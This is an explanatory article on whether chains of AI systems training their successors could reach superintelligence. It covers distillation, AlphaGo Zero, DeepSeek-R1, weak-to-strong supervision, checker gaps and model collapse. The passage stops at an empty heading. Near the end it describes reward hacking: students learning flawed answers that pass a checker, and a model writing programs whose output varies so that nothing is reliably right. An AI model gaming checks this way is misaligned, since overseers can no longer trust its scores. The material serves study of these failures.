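# Could AI systems that train their own successors reach superintelligence, and would real-world experiments slow them down?

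## What does it mean for an AI system to train its successor?

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. The word "self" can mislead, because an existing model generally writes training material, program code or plans for experiments that a developer uses to make a new model, rather than rewriting itself. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), applies the term to everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test, requiring the gains to continue along a sequence of systems, each of which helps produce the next. A model that sped up the building of one successor would fail that test if progress then returned to its old rate.

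A chain of successors is a sequence of AI systems in which each does most of the work of training the next, more capable one. The earlier system in each pair is the teacher and the later one is the student. Such chains are of interest mainly because they might lead to superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the term in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI's own research, that produces years of advances in months or less. Either could happen without the other, since a chain might reach superintelligence at the pace of ordinary engineering, or it might accelerate steeply and then stop well short of superintelligence.

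### How a current model is made

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the development of such a model into stages, and most of the learning happens in two of them.

In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model predicts the next token. An algorithm compares the prediction with the token that follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely next time. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, many facts and much of the reasoning that people have written down. The main inputs are data and compute, the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and test ideas. *The 2026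 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that pre-training is often the stage that needs the most of both. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this training run, the long computation that produces the new model, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

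The second stage, post-training, turns a general text predictor into a model that does useful work. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker decides which attempts succeeded, and an algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever produced the successes. The checker can be a software test, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, another model, or a test in the real world. After training, developers combine the model with other software and make it available to users, which is called deployment.

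Leading companies publish few details of all this, but the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented its own models stage by stage in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The largest has about 375 billion weights. The team pre-trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained it on about 1.9 trillion more of better-chosen material, including long documents and records of AI agents at work (AI systems that take actions over many steps, such as running programs or searching the web). For reinforcement learning, the team trained separate specialist models in five fields, including web search and scientific reasoning. Each practised in an environment such as a search engine, a sealed-off computer or a conversation with a simulated user. The team then merged the specialists' weights into a single model and finished by training it on demonstrations of good work. Post-training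 took about 13 days of computing.

### What an earlier system can give a later one

An existing AI system can enter this process at several points, and it matters which, because the contributions have different limits.

An AI system can contribute most directly to training its successor by producing lessons, which include worked examples, practice tasks and grades. About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens behind K2-Horizon were synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems wrote. The K2 Team took about 250 million mathematics problems and had two existing models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, write out solutions with their reasoning, which came to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The team had no such stock of programming problems, so GPT-OSS-120B wrote the exercises as well, 259 million of them after filtering. It also generated tutoring sessions in which one copy of the model attempted a problem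 without seeing the answer, while a second copy, which had the answer, judged each attempt and asked questions about the faulty step without giving the answer away. Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs in this way is called distillation. However, neither teacher belonged to the K2 family, and the K2 Team decided what they should write. K2-Horizon is therefore evidence that existing AI systems can contribute heavily to training a new one, but not yet that each system in a series can train the next.

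AI systems can also help with research. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides the building of a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, watching over the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). An AI system can take on parts of either. *No Second Run* (2026) describes one attempt by a newly formed team from SII and Xinxu AI, in which agents and people repeated four steps: propose a change, run it, measure the result, and update the process so that the lesson persists. During two trial runs, the agents scanned the internal readings of a network whose parts should share work evenly. They found two layers with a severe imbalance that the overall average had hidden. The team credits the agents with five difficult diagnoses in about a month. Over the same period, the average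 score on 22 tests, taken after one trillion tokens of training, rose from 47.8 in the first trial to 56.8 in the main run. The data and the training settings also changed, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the rise came from the agents' work.

According to the team, that project improved the whole enterprise of people, agents and machinery. The student began from random weights. A teacher that contributes research work doesn't have to pass on what it knows about chemistry or law, because it only has to improve the training process. A teacher can also do both, and agents in the same project produced more than 100 billion tokens of checked records of programming work that went into the student's training data.

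An earlier system can also improve the tools that developers use to build all later ones. One of Ord's examples is using AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a training run. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, systems that search for new algorithms, some of which are then used in the infrastructure for AI development. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds chip designs and manufacturing processes, and suggests that many agents might advance together by dividing up the work. Chan and colleagues observe that developers can use a software improvement almost at once, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

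### Good's argument and its hidden premises

The idea that such help could feed on itself is older than any of these systems. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, put it forward in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and all later machines to be the designs of ultraintelligent machines. His reasoning fits into a few lines:

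1. A machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Good's word for it is "ultraintelligent".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers explains the step from the third line to the fourth in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design a machine better than any that people can design, and therefore better than itself. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

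More depends on two premises that the four lines leave out. One is that every step yields a gain large enough to keep the process going. Chalmers defines AI₁ as the first machine more intelligent than both humans and its own creator, and δ as the margin by which it beats that creator. AI₁ must then be able to create an AI₂ that is better by at least δ, AI₂ must be able to create an AI₃ that is better by δ again, and so on. This rests on an assumption he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If δ is 10%, and every generation is that much better than the last, the chain achieves a hundredfold improvement in 49 generations. But Chalmers also considers a chain in which a gain of 10% leads to one of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. That chain also improves at every step, but it never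 gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

The thesis could also fail if there is a ceiling on intelligence, although Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human thinking is close to what physics allows. Or greater intelligence might not bring greater skill at design. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs only some capacity, perhaps programming, that grows as systems use it to build their successors, and a link between that capacity and the others people care about. The critic Eryk Salvaggio focuses his criticism on this link in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He accepts that reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and coding, where software can check an answer, but denies that these gains are evidence of progress in the other abilities a system would need to drive its own improvement,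 such as noticing that a line of research has failed and starting again. If he is right, a chain of systems could get ever better at programming AI without producing a superintelligence, which would have to excel at nearly all intellectual work.

Good's other unstated premise is that thinking is the only scarce input. He wrote about designing machines, but building them takes other resources too. Developers today design a training process rather than a model's weights, and running that process takes data, electricity, chips and months. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold back a chain of successors: good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, compute and data are limited, some tasks resist automation, and some processes take time. Only the first is mainly about ideas. They judge that the feedback between better systems and faster research could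 overcome all four, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Anthropic, which also expects progress to continue, allows that chip fabrication or the growth of the electricity grid may be the constraint "rather than intelligence itself".

### Where new knowledge comes from

Another reason thought alone may not be enough is that even a clever designer has to find out which of its ideas are true, and training text mostly contains what people had already discovered. A chain of successors can obtain new knowledge in three ways, which differ greatly in speed.

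The quickest kind of experiment runs entirely on computers. The K2 Team used this kind to decide in what proportions to mix web pages, mathematics and other training material. It trained small models on different mixtures, fitted curves to their scores and extended the curves to the size it meant to build. The best of three mixtures for models with 1.5 billion weights was forecast to be the worst for a model with 32 billion. Mathematical text helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while web text became more useful as the models grew. Thinking about the small models' results alone would not have revealed this reversal, and the team used the forecast to choose its mixture. The difference was modest, with the best and worst mixtures about two points apart in forecast average score.

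A physical experiment uses matter, living things or machines, and can go only as fast as they do. To learn if a vaccine works, researchers have to make doses, inject volunteers and wait to see who falls ill. A more intelligent system may design a better vaccine candidate or trial, but it does not make an immune system respond sooner. Chan and colleagues identify biology as one field where advances may have to rely on slower, noisier or costlier feedback from the real world.

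Other knowledge comes only from dealing with people and markets. This is a form of experience, meaning data a system gains by acting and observing the results, rather than data others have recorded. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a simple case already in wide use, a model produces answers, people judge them, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Feedback from markets takes longer. A shop that raises a price learns whether its customers will accept it only after they have had time to go elsewhere, and by then a competitor may have changed its prices too.

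People disagree about how much a chain depends on the slower sources. AI research runs mostly on computers, so a chain that improved only at AI research might need little from laboratories or customers. But superintelligence covers nearly all intellectual work, including medicine, engineering and business, where much of the evidence has to come from outside the computer. Good's four lines also leave out what Ord calls the generation time, the time from one system in the chain to the next, so someone could accept all four and still expect each step to take ten years.

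Two questions therefore need separate answers. The first is whether a chain of successors could lead from present systems to superintelligence, or whether its gains would run out before then. The second is whether its pace would depend on how fast the systems can think or on how long it takes to complete training runs, do laboratory experiments and get responses from people.

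## How can a student system become better than its teacher?

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would only match it, and real copies are usually worse, so a chain of successors that each imitated the one before would never improve. A student can surpass its teacher only if training adds something that the teacher's ordinary answers lack. The improvement can come from a checker's verdicts, extra computing time, random errors cancelling out, a better design, or knowledge that the student already had but didn't use. Developers often combine these sources, but each has limits.

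### Many attempts and a checker

Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 20% of independent tries. The chance that 16 tries all fail is 0.8^16, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. If a reliable checker can pick out the successes, the developer can train the student only on correct solutions, even though 80% of the teacher's attempts are wrong. If the student learns them well, it will succeed on its first try more often than the teacher does, and it can go on to attempt harder problems. The extra ability comes from the checker's verdicts, and getting it requires compute for the many attempts that fail.

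The arithmetic assumes that the teacher has some chance of solving each problem. A teacher that solves the same fifth of the problems every time and never solves the rest also averages 20%, but it gains nothing from trying again. Sixteen tries also help little with a problem that the teacher solves once in a million attempts. Filtering works best on problems that the teacher solves on some attempts and fails on others.

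The Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, describes two methods of this kind. In STaR, from 2022, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, and the developer trains it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The more recent R-Zero uses two copies of one model, a challenger that sets problems and a solver that attempts them. The challenger earns the most reward for problems that the solver gets right about half the time. R-Zero raised the average score of a model with 4 billion weights by 6.49 points on mathematics tests. But it had to label the answers itself because nobody supplied correct ones, and its labels grew less reliable after a few rounds.

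### Search and distillation in AlphaGo Zero

Filtering selects the best of what a teacher already produces. A teacher can also produce better work than usual by spending longer on it, and a student can then learn to reach the same result quickly. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that became "its own teacher", as its developer DeepMind (2017) put it. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop with five steps:

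1. A neural network starts with random weights. Given a position on the board, it outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.
2. Before each move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has seldom tried, and averages the network's estimates of the positions they lead to. The moves it explored most receive the highest new probabilities, which are usually better than the network's first guess.
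3. The program plays both sides of the game to the end, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guess moves closer to the result of the search, and its estimate of the winner moves closer to the actual winner.
5. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger too.

Training minimises (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small term that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result (+1 or −1), v is the network's estimate of it, π is the list of move probabilities from the search, and p is the network's own list. The first term trains the network to predict the result, which is determined by the rules of Go. The second trains it to match the search's move probabilities, so that a later network can produce in one pass what previously took 1,600 simulations.

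The program played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

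A longer run of 40 days showed how much the network had learned. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the full program scored 5,185. The network alone, playing its first guess without search, scored 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had needed search to beat the European champion. Adding search still made the network much stronger, so the network could still learn more from it.

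DeepMind then applied the loop to other games in AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Board games suit the method unusually well because a computer can apply the rules to simulate exactly what follows each move and to determine the final result beyond dispute, both with almost no computation. Few tasks outside games allow either exact simulation or an indisputable result.

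### Trial and checking in language models

In mathematics and programming, software can check a student's work by comparing a final answer with the known one or running a program against tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train a language model to reason. The company started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and gave it no human examples of reasoning. The model made a group of attempts at each question and received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*). The algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to favour attempts that scored above the group's average. If 4 attempts out of 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success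 is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that question.

The checker tested only the final answer, but the model's reasoning also changed. Its solutions grew longer, and it began to check its work, go back and try other approaches. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

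That model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make DeepSeek-R1, the company first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The AIME score after this stage was only 59.0%, which Guo and colleagues attributed to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%. DeepSeek next filtered the model's own answers for new training material, and ended with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers people would prefer. The final score was 79.8%. The company then distilled DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into several smaller models, which outperformed their previous versions.

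Guo and colleagues name three requirements for this kind of training: hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute. They also think the pre-trained model already had much of the potential. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reasoning was new and how much the model could already do on a lucky try. If each system in a chain only makes its teacher's lucky successes dependable, the chain will stop improving when there are no more to find.

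Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's model had been "quite influential" among AI researchers. By the end of 2025, synthetic data and models acting as judges were standard building blocks of leading systems, according to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025). Transformer reports that AI systems now write large numbers of mathematics problems, and developers keep the ones that pass checks as training data for later models.

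### Averaging out random errors

Random errors can cancel out even without a checker. Suppose a teacher answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its errors are independent across tries. If it answers a question 25 times, the majority is right when at least 13 answers are right. The probability of exactly k right answers is C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from 25. Adding this up for k from 13 to 25 gives about 85%. A developer can therefore train a student on majority answers that are right about 85% of the time, even though the teacher's individual answers are right only 60% of the time.

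This gain disappears when errors are shared. If the teacher gives the same answer all 25 times, the majority is right 60% of the time, just like a single answer. Partly shared errors can even make voting harmful, because voting favors whichever answer the teacher tends to give, right or wrong. Suppose half the questions are straightforward and each answer to them is right 80% of the time, while the other half contain a trap and each answer is right only 40% of the time. A single answer is still right 60% of the time on average. The majority is right on nearly all of the straightforward questions but on only about 15% of the traps, for an average of 58%.

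DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on AIME problems rose from 77.9% to 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so wrong attempts are less likely than right ones to agree.

Using several different models as voters solves the problem of shared errors only if the models make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. The researchers therefore started from a measure that corrects for chance, (o − e) / (1 − e), where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Their own version also accounts for how confident the models were and whether they chose the same wrong answer.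 They compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Twenty-five leading models are therefore worth fewer than 25 independent votes. If this trend has continued since early 2025, correcting errors by averaging will become harder as successors improve.

The same overlap affects models that act as checkers. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge free-form answers from two other models without showing it the correct answers. It marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as right, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers directly, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% right and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%. Across nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's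 received higher marks, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

### A larger or better-designed student

Students with different designs can learn different amounts from the same data. Silver and colleagues tested this by training four networks on one fixed collection of games that AlphaGo Zero had already played. Replacing the older type of network with a newer one, in which signals can skip layers, added more than 600 Elo points. Using one network to choose moves and predict the winner, where the older program had used two, added roughly another 600. The experiment shows how much a chain of systems could improve through better designs, even without better training data. It doesn't show a student overtaking its teacher, because the best of the four designs was AlphaGo Zero's own.

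Size can also help a student by making it less likely to copy its teacher's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained students of many sizes on the answers of smaller models and found that larger students repeated fewer of the smaller models' errors. They had expected that large students might reproduce these errors, because they have the capacity to imitate almost anything.

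### A weak teacher and a strong student

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know if people could one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they had weak models supervise strong ones. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to measure how well it could do with ideal teaching. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pre-trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

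Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ideally taught model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ideally taught model. Recovering 0% of the gap means the student did no better than its teacher.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. When the weakest teacher taught the largest student, plain training recovered about 25%. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher, raised this to nearly 80%. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only somewhat smaller and almost nothing when it was far smaller. Students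 did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, where they recovered roughly 10%.

The researchers also trained models in a chain. A small model labelled chess puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the next, and so on. Several small steps recovered more of the gap than one big step. Chaining helped only a little on the language tasks and did not help at all with predicting preferences.

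Burns and colleagues explained this result by proposing that the student already had most of the abilities it needed. It had learned to recognize a cheerful review or a valid inference from pre-training on human text, and the weak labels mainly indicated which of its abilities to use. If that is all that happens, weak-to-strong training alone cannot produce a chain of increasingly capable successors. Each student must first become more capable through more data, more compute or a better design, and the weaker teacher then helps it use those capabilities.

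Later theory has made the conditions more precise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) summarises earlier proofs that a student can surpass its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes, and that the gain grows with how far the student departs from the teacher's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) analyses how training a simplified network on a weak teacher's scores can draw out features the student acquired in pre-training.

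Goel and colleagues found that the teacher sometimes contributes knowledge too. They paired four small teachers with three larger students on 15 language tasks. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing the teachers' 79.2%. They then compared these students with students trained on correct answers. On questions that the students trained on correct answers got right and the teachers got wrong, the weakly taught students were right 71.9% of the time, which only their own knowledge can explain. On questions that the teachers got right and the students trained on correct answers got wrong, the weakly taught students were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues interpret this second result as knowledge passing from teacher to student, although some of it could be luck on two-choice questions. Gains were also larger on tasks where teacher and student made different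 mistakes.

These gains may not carry over to new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used weak models to train stronger ones to judge which of two answers is more helpful or less harmful. They then tested the students on other datasets of such judgements. One student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.52 on another. Keeping the student's internal representations close to their pre-trained state improved results overall, but one student that still beat its teacher on its training dataset fell 2.61 points behind it on new data.

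A more promising method changes what the weak teacher passes on. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a student that scored 56.7% on the AIME. Their teacher, a much smaller model, had risen from 28.5% to 51.3% through reinforcement learning. Training the student to imitate it dragged the student down to about 50%. They then compared the teacher with its own earlier self and passed on only the difference. For each response y to a question x, they computed

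Δ(y | x) = log (teacher after) − log (teacher before)

where the two terms are the probabilities that the teacher gave to that response after and before its reinforcement learning. Training makes the student more likely to give responses for which Δ is positive and less likely to give those for which it is negative, while a penalty keeps it near its starting point. If reinforcement learning had tripled the small model's chance of rechecking a sum, the student would shift towards rechecking too, without picking up the small model's weaker grasp of algebra. The student rose to 63.1%. Another student improved from 72.5% to 77.6%, although it had started more than 20 points above its teacher.

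This method still depends on a checker, which produced the teacher's own gain. Developers can run the trials and checks on a small model, which takes less compute, and then transfer the benefit to a large one. Feng and colleagues raised a model's score from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on 8 chips, which they compare with at least a week of direct reinforcement learning on 32 chips.

Other recent work uses weak teachers in similar ways. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines several weak models to find a direction of improvement for a stronger one. In *Allspark* (2026), a weak teacher first practises with a copy of itself, then takes turns with a stronger model in writing out the reasoning. The stronger model, which gets no further training, gives the final answer. *SwS* (2025) had a generally weaker teacher label new problems in areas where the student was poor, and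 discarded those on which the teacher and student consistently disagreed. The student improved after training on the remaining problems.

### The gap between producing and checking answers

Most of these methods need some way to recognise a good answer. Where no proof checker or software test exists, a model has to do the checking, and improvement then depends on a model being better at judging answers than at producing them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this difference. Model g scores the answers that model f produces, and the better-scoring answers are given more weight. The gap is the average quality of the answers after this reweighting minus their average quality before it. If g can't tell good answers from bad, the gap is zero and filtering doesn't improve the answers.

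They list three conditions for a model to improve on its own work. Its answers must vary in quality, its checks must pick out better answers more often than chance would, and training on the filtered answers must raise the model's quality to near theirs without much loss. The improvement in one round is then at least the gap in quality between the filtered answers and the original ones, minus whatever is lost in training.

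*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why checking an answer can be easier than producing it. A computational gap exists because some problems, such as a large Sudoku, take long to solve and moments to check. An aesthetic gap exists when a model recognises good writing that it can't match. A factual gap exists when a model can pick a name from a list but can't recall it. Davidson and colleagues taught eight models invented facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases, and the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. A factual gap could help a student recall what its training text contained, but it can't add facts that the text lacked. Computational gaps are more useful to a chain of successors, because the correct solution to a hard problem may not be written down anywhere.

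Checking often takes less computation too. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), GPT-4o did no better on 181 mathematics problems when it answered them itself than when it checked a much smaller model's answers. Checking used an average of 193 tokens per problem, while answering used 483.

However, a checker that makes mistakes is much less useful on hard problems. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a checker's usefulness as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. For example, a checker might accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If a teacher is right 20% of the time, then out of 100 attempts the checker accepts 18 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so 69% of the lessons are correct, a gain of 49 points. If the teacher is right only 1% of the time, the same checker accepts about 1 right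 answer and 10 wrong ones, so more than nine in ten lessons are false. The checker therefore has to become stricter as a chain moves to problems its teachers rarely solve.

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on nine sets of tasks. Models improved least when they checked their own answers and most when a model from a different family checked them. Checking helped more in mathematics and logic than in other subjects. Stronger models were no better at improving themselves, because they too readily accepted wrong answers that resembled their own reasoning. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues, who found that the gain from self-checking, relative to the room left for improvement, grows with pre-training compute. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already get much of this gain by checking their work as they solve a problem, which leaves fewer mistakes for a separate check to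 catch. Qwen3 models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much less a model improves by checking its own answers than by training with true ones. They trained models on puzzles about two or three islanders, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, and tested them on puzzles with up to eight. A model with 4 billion weights started at 31.0%. It reached 44.8% with the best method that relied on its own judgements and 53.3% with true answers. On the hardest puzzles, with six to eight islanders, it rose from 10.3% to 17.5% after one round of self-checking, and to 30.2% when a round with true answers followed. A model with 1 billion weights hardly gained from checking itself, moving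 from 7.8% to 8.4%. But a capable enough model could nearly replace an outside checker on these puzzles. One with 12 billion weights, which criticised and revised its solutions over several turns, reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true answers.

Repeating the process brings smaller returns because each round of training narrows the gap that drives improvement, which is the gap between a model's ability to solve problems and its ability to check answers. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) models the two abilities as affecting each other. In its model, both change more slowly as the gap narrows, and progress may stop before the gap closes. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on their own filtered answers, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, as quickly in larger models as in smaller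 ones.

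## When does a chain of teachers stall or go wrong?

A chain can also go backwards, with each student worse than its teacher. The best-known example is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety and accuracy.

### How copying loses rare cases

Suppose that one in every 1,000 sentences people write mentions a rare disease. A teacher model that has learned this proportion exactly writes 1,000 sentences, and a student model learns only from those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. In that case the student never writes about the disease, and neither does any later model in the chain. If two sentences mention it, the student will mention it twice as often as people do. The frequency of a topic therefore drifts up and down from one generation to the next, but once it reaches zero it stays there. Rare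 topics start closest to zero, so they usually vanish first.

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, gives the rate at which this simple kind of copying loses variety, measured as the chance that two outputs picked at random are different. If each generation copies the proportions it finds in N outputs of the previous one, this chance is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N per generation. With N = 1,000, about 90% of the variety is left after 100 generations and 37% after 1,000. Larger samples slow the loss but don't end it. Real training adds other errors. Besides finite samples, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two kinds that build up over generations: a model may be too simple to represent everything in its data, and training may not find the best weights.

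Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem in 2024. They trained series of models, each on the output of the one before it, using types that ranged from simple statistical models to language models. As Zenil recounts, the models quickly lost variety, starting with the rarest cases.

### Keeping real data

This kind of collapse happens when synthetic data replace human data, but developers can keep the human data and mix the two. Suppose a share α of each generation's training data is human and the rest comes from the previous model. If each new model reproduces this mixture exactly, its difference from the human data is 1 − α times the previous model's. With 10% human data in every generation, less than a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 generations.

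The share of real data can even fall towards zero, if it falls slowly enough. Zenil shows that the difference still eventually disappears with shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but that half of it remains permanently with shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. In an earlier version of his paper, he claimed to have proved that collapse is inevitable as the share approaches zero, but he dropped that claim in the revised version.

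Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough to prevent collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse follows when synthetic data fully replace real data, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the result. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies the type of model behind many image generators, 10% fresh data per generation was too little to stop errors from accumulating. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar dispute about adding each generation's output to all the earlier data. Some researchers found that the error levels off, while others argue that this only delays collapse. Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different procedures, since keeping old data, adding fresh data and replacing everything have different effects.

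Developers can also change what a student learns from synthetic text. The method in *ForTIFAI* (2025) ignores tokens that the model already predicts with high confidence, which allowed models to tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites evidence that training on more synthetic data keeps helping if a checker verifies the data. A checker can't bring back a topic that has dropped out of the teacher's output, but human text can. Developers already have that text, and the risk of model collapse gives them good reason to keep it, so collapse is only a weak reason to expect every chain of successors to fail.

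### How checker errors compound

Filtering raises a different problem, because errors that the checker misses can carry over into later rounds. Suppose a teacher is right 20% of the time, and its checker passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, the checker passes 20 right answers and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, so one in six of the answers the student learns from is wrong.

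The error rate in the next round depends on why the checker missed those four wrong answers. Assume that the student is right as often as its lessons were, which is 83% of the time. If the checker's lapses are random, it again passes only 5% of the wrong answers, and about 1% of the next lessons are wrong. But the four answers may share a flaw that the checker never notices. The student then repeats that flaw in 17% of its answers, and the checker passes them all. About one lesson in six stays wrong in every later round, even though the checker marks every answer correct.

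Reinforcement learning can make matters worse, because it rewards any answer that passes the checker. The student can then learn to give wrong answers that pass, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose that on a harder problem 1% of attempts are right and another 4% contain the flaw that the checker misses. Both kinds earn the full reward. If training makes both more common in proportion until every attempt passes, the student's score rises from 5% to 100%, but 80% of its answers are wrong. If the flawed answer is easier to learn, it may replace the right one entirely.

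Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, produced this kind of collapse in an experiment. A model wrote short Python programs and practised predicting what they would print. In one version, it gave 16 answers to each task, and an answer earned more reward when more of the others matched it. The researchers first allowed only programs that ran properly and printed the same thing twice into training. Accuracy rose from about 14% to 67%, although the reward never depended on the true output. When they allowed every program, the answers agreed almost perfectly within about 200 training steps, but fewer than 1% were right. Rewarding true answers didn't prevent the collapse. The model began to write programs whose output varied from run to run, so no answer was reliably right.

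When Pu and colleagues let through just 5% of the programs that had failed the check, the gap between the average reward and true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores on separate tests held up until a much larger share of failed programs got through, so a developer who watched only those scores would have noticed the problem late.

### Systems that write their own practice tasks

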